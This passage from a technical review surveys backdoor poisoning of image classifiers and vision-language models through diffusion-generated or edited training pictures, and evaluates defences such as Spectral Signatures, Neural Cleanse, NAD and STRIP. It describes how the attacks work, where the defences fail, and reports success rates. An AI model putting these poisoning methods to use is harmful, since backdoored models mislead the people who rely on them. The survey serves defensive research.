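The publisher of a bait dataset is an exception, because this attacker generates the whole training set and could train a surrogate on it. The generator that made the clean pictures would also already produce the right kind of image. Correctly labelled poison would remove the thousands of wrong labels that are a bait dataset's most obvious flaw. Nobody seems to have published an experiment on this. The resulting classifier would still do badly on real photographs, and if a user added real pictures, the surrogate would match the user's classifier less closely.

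### Stable Diffusion in place of a specialised model

The GDP paper raises the possibility that a general text-to-image model, given suitable descriptions, could replace the specialised diffusion model. Two attacks from 2026 partly do this. Both use Stable Diffusion 1.4, which anyone can download, but they start from existing pictures.

*CBV* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) attacks vision-language models that write captions or answer questions about pictures. The attack aims to make the model call people dogs whenever the trigger, a faint pattern of noise, covers the picture. The method takes a clean picture with its correct caption, adds noise to the picture, and uses Stable Diffusion to remove it. At each step, two guidance terms pull the result towards a picture with the trigger and towards that picture's description. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, measures how close the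 result is to both. The method changes only the most important region of the picture, to avoid the visible specks that older clean-label attacks leave in plain backgrounds.

With 5 percent of the data poisoned, CBV succeeded 84 to 88 percent of the time on four models. Five older clean-label attacks, most of them designed for classifiers, stayed below 15 percent. Four of the five dirty-label attacks in the comparison did slightly better than CBV, at 88 to 95 percent. Removing the description's guidance reduced success by about 11 points on the two models where Guo and colleagues tested this.

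The attack worked with a general diffusion model and a general surrogate model. It did not need a diffusion model trained on the victim's data or a copy of the victim's model. But the attacker does need captioned pictures to alter, so the method belongs with dataset access.

*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* considers victims who have few pictures and use Stable Diffusion to make four variants of each. It first applies existing clean-label attacks to such variants. The average success rate of COMBAT, which trains a network to produce the trigger, fell from 22.70 percent on real pictures to 7.86 percent on the variants, and that of *Narcissus* fell from 25.31 to 18.35 percent.

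Their own attack, InvLBA, puts the trigger into the latent, the small grid of numbers on which Stable Diffusion works. Partway through the process, it changes the grid z to

z′ = (1 + w) · z + b

The attacker uses the same values of w and b for every poisoned picture, and finds them beforehand by adjusting them until a surrogate classifier assigns the altered pictures to the target class. The remaining denoising steps then make the change hard to see. Twenty people each tried to pick out the picture with the trigger from groups of five. They were wrong 80.22 percent of the time, and random guessing would be wrong 80 percent of the time.

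InvLBA succeeded 71.74 percent of the time on average over six datasets when a fifth of the target class was poisoned. Its success rate ranged from 39.91 percent on a dataset with 196 types of car to 98.27 percent on a reduced CIFAR-10. When the victim's network differed from the surrogate, the success rate was between 50 and 98 percent.

The researchers attribute the older attacks' failure to how confidently a clean classifier still recognises the target class after the trigger is added. A more confident classifier relies less on the trigger. On one dataset, this confidence rose from 0.33 for real pictures to 0.45 for generated ones, which fits the explanation. On pictures of pets, it rose only from 0.29 to 0.30, yet COMBAT's success rate fell from 18.08 to 4.40 percent, so confidence cannot be the only cause.

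InvLBA needs the victim's original images, both to train the surrogate and to generate the variants. Lu and colleagues generate correctly labelled poison from a class name alone, but only after modifying the generator. No unmodified text-to-image model has yet produced effective clean-label poison from a description alone.

### Real objects as triggers

GDP, CBV and InvLBA all use digital triggers. The *Narcissus* pattern also works in front of a camera, but it is conspicuous. Dao and colleagues (2026) used ordinary objects as triggers. They perturbed real photographs and did not use a diffusion model, but their attack is the best available evidence on whether correctly labelled poison can teach a network to react to a real object.

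The victim takes a network trained by someone else on a large dataset and adapts it to a new task. The victim may train only the last layer or the whole network, and the second is harder for the attacker. The attacker can read the training data, can perturb a small part of the target class, and knows the type of network, but cannot influence the labels. The attacker also has photographs that show the trigger alongside the class to be misclassified, but none of these go into the training set.

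The first task was to recognise 100 people. Ten volunteers posed for 3,344 ordinary photographs and 9,790 with one of seven triggers, and the other 90 people came from a public collection. The second task was to recognise 46 kinds of animal, for which the team took 1,406 photographs of cats with a tennis ball, a phone or a book. The backdoored model was supposed to classify a cat with a ball as a koala and a cat with a phone as a red panda.

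Dao and colleagues describe the attack as compressing a dirty-label dataset into a few correctly labelled pictures. They tried three ways of doing this:

- Gradient matching uses the cosine formula above. The attacker's loss also takes into account how strongly the network still favours the true class.
- Parameter matching compares weights instead of gradients. The attacker perturbs the koalas so that one training step on them brings the weights close to where several steps on mislabelled cats would have taken them.
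- Feature matching looks at a network's internal description of each picture, and brings the average for the perturbed koalas close to the average for cats with a ball.

Because the weights change during training, the team repeatedly retrained its surrogates on the latest version of the poison. It poisoned 26 to 30 pictures in each test, a tenth of the target class and less than 0.3 percent of the data, again with a limit of 16 levels. The table shows average success over three runs, next to that of real trigger photographs with false labels:

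| Trigger | Part of network trained | Mislabelled photographs | Gradient matching | Parameter matching | Feature matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | Last layer | 99.3% | 95.2% | 88.6% | 98.2% |
| Sunglasses | All | 99.5% | 99.1% | 65.8% | 99.3% |
| Fake beard | Last layer | 99.7% | 99.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Fake beard | All | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Tennis ball | Last layer | 89.9% | 95.1% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
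| Tennis ball | All | 73.0% | 75.3% | 26.9% | 59.2% |
| Phone | Last layer | 77.9% | 87.1% | 84.7% | 87.7% |
| Phone | All | 56.4% | 61.5% | 2.2% | 32.2% |

On faces, where sunglasses and beards are always in the same place, almost every attack worked. On animals, gradient matching beat the mislabelled photographs in all four tests, though its 2.3-point lead with the tennis ball and full training is smaller than the variation between runs. The other two methods beat the mislabelled photographs only when the victim trained just the last layer.

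Dao and colleagues conclude that their poison teaches a network more general features of the trigger, whereas a network given a few mislabelled photographs tends to memorise them. But the comparison favours their method, because it extracts information from half of all the trigger photographs of the class, which for cats would be about 230 per object, while the mislabelled poison contains only about 30. They also measured success on all the trigger photographs, including the half they had used to make the poison, so success rates might be lower on new photographs.

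Poisoning more of the images raised the success rate sharply. In another series of tests with the tennis ball, gradient matching succeeded 16.5 percent of the time when 2.5 percent of the koala images were poisoned, 64.6 percent when 10 percent were, and 93.2 percent when 30 percent were.

The attack hardly transferred between types of network. Poison made with a ResNet-18 surrogate succeeded 81.5 percent of the time on ResNet-18 and at most 0.4 percent of the time on three other types. Using a group of surrogates that covered all four types raised success to between 87 and 94 percent on three of them and 37 percent on the fourth, a small transformer. As with GDP, the group included every network tested, so an attacker who doesn't guess the victim's type might still fail.

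The method also requires someone to take hundreds of photographs of cats with balls, which is the kind of labour that generative models were supposed to save. An attacker could try to make these pictures with an image editor instead. The pictures would stay on the attacker's computer and be used only to calculate the perturbations, so nobody else would see odd-looking edits or wrong labels. But they would still have to resemble real scenes closely. When Dao and colleagues pasted a picture of the ball onto cats and used the results as mislabelled poison, the attack's success rate on real photographs with full training was 26.6 percent, compared with 73.0 percent when the poison was photographs of real balls. They did not test balls drawn by a diffusion model.

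## How well defences detect and remove each kind of poison

A defender can screen the data before training, change the training, inspect or repair the finished model, or check each picture the model receives in use. Researchers designed many standard defences for triggers made of small pixel patterns. Abbasi and colleagues point out that defences which look for local or low-level anomalies often fail when the trigger is an ordinary object. According to Yang and colleagues, Wenger's team had already found that most defences it tested caught physical attacks on face recognition, which use photographed triggers, only about 40 percent of the time.

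### Comparing files and labels

Poison is easiest to detect in an altered copy of a public dataset, because the user can compare the copy with the original. A quick way to do this is to compare the files' hashes, short codes that change if any part of a file changes. If the publisher of the copy has resized all the pictures, every hash will differ, but the user can still match each picture to the most similar original and compare the labels. If a picture is labelled as a cat in the original and a dog in the copy, the user can reject it without further investigation.

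Curators of datasets that consist of web addresses can publish a hash of each file with its address. Users can then reject any file that a new owner of the domain has replaced, but they also lose harmless images that a site has only recompressed. This check is impossible for a bait dataset, which has no original to compare against.

Checking labels against pictures can detect poison made by either editing or generation, as long as the poison is dirty-label. A vision-language model can check whether each picture matches its label. In the earlier bait dataset example, 1,875 of 18,750 pictures have the wrong label. Suppose the model catches 95 percent of these and wrongly rejects 2 percent of the correctly labelled pictures. This removes about 1,781 poisoned pictures and 338 good ones, which lowers the poisoning ratio from 10 percent to about 0.6 percent. Yang and colleagues did not test ratios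 below 5 percent, so it is unknown whether their backdoor would survive.

Wang and colleagues list VDC, which checks whether images match their labels, among existing defences, but they did not test their attack against it. Their dog pictures would be harder to catch than a cat labelled "dog", because the checker has to recognise that a dog with a flower is not a Maltese. An attacker can also get past a checker by adjusting a digital trigger, as Al Nahian and colleagues did, but cannot adjust a real tennis ball in the same way. This kind of check cannot detect clean-label poison, because the labels are correct.

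### Spectral Signatures

Another way to screen data is to look at how a trained network represents it. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, first train a network on the suspicious dataset. For each picture xᵢ under a given label, they take the list of numbers R(xᵢ) that the network computes in one of its later layers. They then find the direction v in which these lists vary most, and give each picture an outlier score:

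τᵢ = ( (R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v )²

Here R̄ is the average list for that label. If the dataset contains poison, v tends to point from the ordinary pictures towards the poisoned ones, because the network has learned to represent the trigger strongly. Suppose 95 real dogs lie at 0 along this direction and five cats with a ball lie at 10. The average is 0.5, so each dog scores 0.25 and each cat 90.25. Under every label, the defender removes the highest-scoring pictures, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned pictures expected, and trains a new network on the rest.

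Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate the two groups if the distance between their averages satisfies

distance² ≥ 6σ² / ε

where ε is the share of poison under the label, which must be below one half, and σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group. With 5 percent poison, a distance of about 11σ is enough. With 1 percent, the required distance is about 24σ. These are guarantees, and the method may work at shorter distances.

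In tests on CIFAR-10 with a few marked pixels as the trigger, the method often removed all of the poison. After retraining, the network misclassified marked test pictures at a rate within one percentage point of a clean network's.

Neither Yang and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report testing the method on their object triggers. The high share of poison in a bait dataset could itself be a problem for the method. In the earlier example, at an overall poisoning ratio of 10 percent, a third of the pictures labelled "dog" are poison, so a defender who knew this would have to discard half of the pictures under every label. At 20 percent, half of the pictures labelled "dog" are poison and the guarantee no longer applies.

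The method was the most effective of seven defences against GDP, the attack that generates correctly labelled pictures. With 50 poisoned pictures in CIFAR-10, it cut attack success by two-thirds, from 47.71 to 16.21 percent, while accuracy fell from 92.15 to 90.13 percent. *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* presents the attack as bypassing all seven defences, which is true only in the sense that some of the backdoor survives. The researchers tuned the defences to keep accuracy high and acknowledge that stronger settings could weaken the attack further.

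An older clean-label attack was harder to find. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) applied Spectral Signatures to sets of 800 pictures, 100 of them poisoned, and gave the defence the class to search. The defence flagged 135 pictures in each set. For most pairs of classes, none of the flagged pictures were poisoned, and for the best pair, the defence found about half of the poison. The researchers attribute this to how little their poisoned pictures differed from ordinary ones in the network's representation. GDP's poison may stand out more, but the results are not directly comparable, because this test counted the poisoned pictures found, while GDP's measured how often the attack still succeeded.

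### Detecting synthetic pictures

A synthetic-image detector is a classifier that separates generated pictures from photographs. It is more useful against poison made by editing images with a diffusion model than against a fully generated dataset.

An editor such as InstructPix2Pix regenerates every pixel, so it can leave traces far from the object it adds, such as a ball. Edited pictures may therefore stand out in a dataset of real photographs even if the object looks perfect.

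In Yang and colleagues' set of 18,741 training pictures with 5 percent edited, a detector that caught 90 percent of the edited pictures and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the photographs would flag about 843 edited pictures and 890 photographs. More than half of its alarms would be false. But all the edited pictures are labelled "dog", so the detector would flag about 23 percent of the pictures with that label and only 5 percent of the others, a difference that would justify a closer look.

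A perfect detector of synthetic images would flag every picture in a bait dataset. The user would learn that the dataset is synthetic, but not that it is poisoned. Legitimate datasets can also contain synthetic pictures, as the medical ones in *CytoDiff* and *CLUE* did. A rule against synthetic pictures would reject such data in the fields where bait datasets are most plausible.

Watermarks and provenance records can confirm that a picture is synthetic, but not that it is poisoned. Some commercial generators hide a signal in their pictures or attach a signed record of how they were made, and an honest publisher's pictures may carry the same marks. A missing mark proves little, because an attacker who runs an open model privately can leave it out, and resizing a dataset's pictures often strips the records from the files. A signed record from a camera would be stronger evidence that a picture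 is a photograph, but most existing datasets have none.

Neither Yang and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report tests with detectors, watermarks or provenance records, so it is unclear how well these would work against their poison.

### Changing how the model trains

Some defences train on data that may contain poison and try to keep the network from learning the backdoor. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) assumes that a network learns a backdoor faster than it learns the ordinary classes, so it picks out the training pictures with the smallest losses and makes the network unlearn them.

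ABL worked well against a fixed patch but poorly against edited objects. Wang and colleagues poisoned 5 percent of their dog pictures and found that ABL reduced the success rate of BadNets, which uses a fixed patch, from 99.57 to 1.86 percent. The success rate of their own attack, VSSC, fell only from 95.65 to 64.72 percent with a red flower as the trigger and from 89.69 to 73.85 percent with a harness. The difference may arise because the objects vary in appearance, so a network probably learns them more slowly than a fixed patch. The poisoned pictures would then lack the unusually small early losses that ABL uses to find them.

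Two other methods limit the effect of individual pictures. Differentially private training adds noise to the gradients so that no single picture can change the weights much. Mixup blends pairs of training pictures and their labels in the same proportions, such as 70 percent dog and 30 percent cat. Against GDP, private training cut attack success from 47.71 to 27.65 percent, and mixup cut it to 24.40 percent. Mixup lowered accuracy by only half a percentage point. ABL reduced GDP's success to 27.56 percent and lowered accuracy by about two points.

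Newer defences directly target meaningful triggers. Abbasi and colleagues describe two that work during fine-tuning, Causality-inspired Backdoor Defense and Semantic Shield. They create plausible variants of a picture or penalise answers that do not fit its content, so that the model stops treating an irrelevant object as evidence for a class. For the ball, this could mean training the model to give the same answer for the same cat with and without it. These methods need access to the training process and often extra knowledge about the classes. They can also be less effective when an attacker hides the trigger within normal variation, and Abbasi and colleagues recommend combining them with data screening.

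### Searching the model for a trigger

*Neural Cleanse* examines a finished model without its training data. In a backdoored model, a small change is enough to turn any picture into the target class, because the trigger acts as a shortcut. The method therefore looks for the smallest pattern that moves pictures into each class. It places a pattern Δ on a picture x through a mask m, which has a value between 0 and 1 at each pixel:

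x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

It then searches for the m and Δ that minimise

loss( f(x′), t ) + λ · |m|

over a set of clean pictures. The first term is small when the model f assigns the changed pictures to class t, and the second keeps the mask small. After repeating this for every class, the defender compares the mask sizes. If s is the size for one class, its anomaly index is

index = |s − median| / (1.4826 · MAD)

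where MAD is the median distance of all the sizes from their own median. An unusually small mask with an index above 2 marks a suspected target class. In the original tests on patches and watermarks, all six backdoored models had an index above 3 and all six clean ones were below 2.

Yang and colleagues applied both this method and Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), a repair method explained below, to their models. They do not say which poisoning ratio they used, so the table gives the range of attack success before repair across all the ratios they tested.

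| Poison | Anomaly index, clean model | Anomaly index, backdoored model | Attack success before NAD | Attack success after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited ball | 1.52 | 1.68 | 77–80% | 62.40% |
| Edited book | 1.57 | 1.60 | 76–77% | 39.86% |
| Generated ball | 1.06 | 4.46 | 88–90% | 77.87% |
| Generated book | 1.31 | 2.19 | 97–98% | 89.70% |

The paper's text gives an index below 2 as the sign of a backdoor, which is backwards, but its conclusion correctly treats an index above 2 as the sign. *Neural Cleanse* missed both models trained on edited poison and flagged both trained on generated poison, though it only narrowly flagged the one with the book trigger. In this test, generated poison was easier to detect but harder to remove than edited poison.

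### Whether trigger size explains the detection

Yang and colleagues suggest that *Neural Cleanse* found the generated triggers because they were larger, but the experiments in *Neural Cleanse* suggest that larger triggers are harder to detect. Enlarging a white square on traffic signs also enlarged the recovered mask. Once the square was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about 19 percent of the picture, the mask no longer stood out from those of the other classes. The defence could detect triggers covering up to 39 percent of the picture in a model with 1,283 classes, but only up to 18 percent in one with ten. Yang and colleagues had five classes, so large triggers should have been especially hard to find.

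Those experiments used squares in a fixed position, but the size of a ball in a picture does not necessarily determine the size of the mask. A model might respond to a small patch of the ball's colour and texture. Tennis balls look more alike than books, so a small pattern may imitate them more easily. That would fit the higher index for the generated ball, even though the generated book had the higher attack success.

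With five classes, the index also depends heavily on the mask sizes of the four classes that are not the target. If the five sizes are 30, 90, 100, 110 and 125, the median is 100 and the MAD is 10, so the smallest mask has an index of 4.7. If they are 30, 70, 100, 140 and 150, the median is still 100 but the MAD is 40, and the same small mask has an index of 1.2. Generated pictures of a class tend to look alike, which might make the other masks more similar in size and the target easier to spot. Yang and colleagues report only the index, not the mask sizes needed to check this. They also do not say whether the flagged class was "dog".

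*Neural Cleanse* had no effect on GDP, whose attack success stayed at 47.71 percent. The standard search looks for a pattern that works on all classes, while GDP's trigger is meant to work on only one. *Neural Cleanse* also describes a version for such triggers that searches each pair of classes separately, and this version found a backdoor of that kind in a test on handwritten digits. The GDP paper does not report results for it.

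### Removing the backdoor from the model

Pruning aims to remove neurons that respond to the trigger but hardly at all to clean pictures. The method in *Fine-Pruning* (2018) feeds clean pictures to the model, removes the least active neurons first, and then fine-tunes what remains on clean data. In its tests of pruning on faces, speech and traffic signs, the backdoor failed only after pruning had removed 68 to 82 percent of the neurons in a late layer, but accuracy stayed close to the original.

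Yang and colleagues found that their backdoors, from both edited and generated poison, survived the removal of many filters, groups of neurons that each detect one feature. Fine-pruning worked better for Wang and colleagues, reducing attack success from 95.65 to 18.39 percent with the flower and from 89.69 to 26.46 percent with the harness. The difference may come from fine-tuning, the second step of fine-pruning, since Yang and colleagues describe and plot only the pruning. A neuron that helps to recognise a ball may also respond to other round or yellow things, so it is never dormant and pruning alone will miss it.

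Wang and colleagues also tried three other repairs. Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) removes the neurons that are most sensitive to small changes in the weights. DDE looks for backdoor neurons by the distribution of their values before activation. I-BAU searches for changes to the input that mislead the model and trains it to resist them. The table shows what remained of each attack on edited or patched test pictures, and the clean accuracy of the two VSSC models:

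| Defence | BadNets success | Flower success | Harness success | Clean accuracy, flower / harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.57% | 95.65% | 89.69% | 89.20% / 90.13% |
| Fine-pruning | 6.14% | 18.39% | 26.46% | 80.67% / 79.47% |
| ANP | 0.00% | 16.22% | 60.15% | 82.00% / 85.73% |
| DDE | 5.43% | 87.79% | 86.77% | 87.33% / 89.47% |
| I-BAU | 1.29% | 16.39% | 1.38% | 81.87% / 79.20% |

All four defences nearly eliminated the backdoor triggered by the BadNets patch. Among the edited objects, only the harness backdoor was nearly eliminated, and only by i-BAU. The repairs that worked on the objects lowered accuracy by 7 to 11 points. Even a successful repair did not fully restore correct classification. After fine-pruning, the model recognised the correct breed in 45 percent of pictures with a flower and gave more than a third of them a wrong label other than the attacker's.

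Against GDP, ANP reduced attack success to 29.89 percent but lowered accuracy by almost ten points, to 82.52 percent.

NAD keeps all the neurons and changes what they respond to. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, copy the backdoored model and fine-tune the copy on a small set of clean pictures. This copy becomes the teacher, and the original model is the student. At several layers, they calculate an attention map A, which adds up the squared activity of all the channels at each position in the picture. The student trains on the clean pictures with the loss

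classification loss + β · Σ ‖ A_T / ‖A_T‖ − A_S / ‖A_S‖ ‖

where T stands for the teacher, S for the student, and the sum runs over the layers. If a map has two positions with values (3, 4) for the teacher and (4, 3) for the student, dividing by their lengths gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and the distance is 0.28. Reducing it moves the student's attention to where the teacher looks. The weight β sets how strongly this counts.

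With 5 percent of the clean training data, NAD reduced the average success of six older attacks from 99.04 to 7.22 percent, compared with 37.36 percent for fine-tuning alone. Accuracy fell by 2.66 points. But Li and colleagues chose β separately for each attack, and a real defender does not know which attack to expect.

NAD did much worse on the models of Yang and colleagues, where between 40 and 90 percent of the attacks still succeeded. They conclude that NAD mitigates backdoors from edited poison but is less effective against generated poison. The difference is clear for the book, where NAD removed about half of the edited trigger's success and less than a tenth of the generated trigger's. It is smaller for the ball, where NAD removed about a fifth of the edited trigger's success and about an eighth of the generated trigger's.

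Larger triggers may have left a stronger backdoor that takes more training to erase. Fine-tuning on generated pictures may also have given the classifier little to correct, because it was trained on such pictures and makes almost no mistakes on new ones. Its 99.93 percent accuracy after NAD suggests that this test also used only generated pictures. Repairing the model with real photographs might work better and would also address its poor accuracy on them.

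*Neural Cleanse* offers a different repair for models it has flagged. The defender pastes the recovered pattern onto clean pictures, keeps their correct labels, and trains the model on them. In the original tests, this reduced attack success to 6.7 percent or less on all six models. Yang and colleagues did not try it on their generated-data models, although those were the ones in which the search had found something. Neither they nor Wang and colleagues reported whether any repair stopped real objects in photographs from triggering the backdoor.

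### Testing on real photographs

A user can detect a model trained on a generated dataset by testing it on a few photographs. Yang and colleagues measured an accuracy of about 60 percent for such a model. At 60 percent accuracy, a model has about a 0.05 percent chance of classifying at least 19 of 20 photographs correctly, so a user who tests 20 would almost certainly notice the low accuracy.

This test detects poor training data rather than poisoning, so an unpoisoned synthetic dataset could fail just as badly. It is weaker against edited datasets, because models trained on them lose less accuracy. Images from Lu and colleagues' tampered generator would pass, because they improved the classifier.

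The user could look for the backdoor itself by photographing the same subjects with and without various everyday objects and checking whether one particular label keeps replacing the correct one. This is slow when the trigger is unknown. Searching the dataset for objects that appear unusually often under one label would reduce the number of objects to test, although tennis balls beside dogs would be unlikely to raise suspicion.

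### Checking pictures in use

The last chance to stop an attack is when a picture reaches the model. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, blend each incoming picture with several others and look at how much the predictions vary. An ordinary cat blended with a chair or a bottle should give changing, uncertain answers. If a strong trigger is present, the model should keep choosing the target class. The measure is entropy:

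H = −Σ pₖ · log₂ pₖ

Here pₖ is the predicted probability of class k. The entropy is 2.32 if the model gives all five classes equal probability, and 0.32 if it gives "dog" 96 percent and each other class 1 percent. STRIP rejects pictures whose average entropy is below a threshold.

Yang and colleagues found similar entropies for pictures with and without the trigger, for both objects and both ways of making the poison, so STRIP did not separate them. Blending in another picture may hide a ball or make it too faint to activate the backdoor. *MISA* (2021) found that a digital trigger in the main part of a traffic sign could raise the entropy above that of clean pictures, the reverse of the pattern STRIP relies on, so no threshold works in such cases. Against GDP, STRIP reduced attack success only from 47.71 to 39.21 percent.

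### Matching the check to the attacker's access

The experiments above cover only some of the pairings in this table. The others follow from how each attack works.

| Source of the poison | Most suitable checks | Checks likely to miss it or mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Edited copy of a public dataset | Comparison with the original, label checks, share of synthetic pictures under each label | *Neural Cleanse*, STRIP |
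| Bait dataset generated from class names | Label checks, testing on real photographs, *Neural Cleanse* | Comparison with an original, synthetic-image detectors, STRIP |
| Correctly labelled poison in an existing dataset | Comparison with the original if there is one, Spectral Signatures, mixup | Label checks, standard *Neural Cleanse* |
| Tampered generator that adds a trigger to correctly labelled pictures | Comparison with pictures from another generator, inspection of the trained classifier | Label checks, synthetic-image detectors, accuracy on real photographs |
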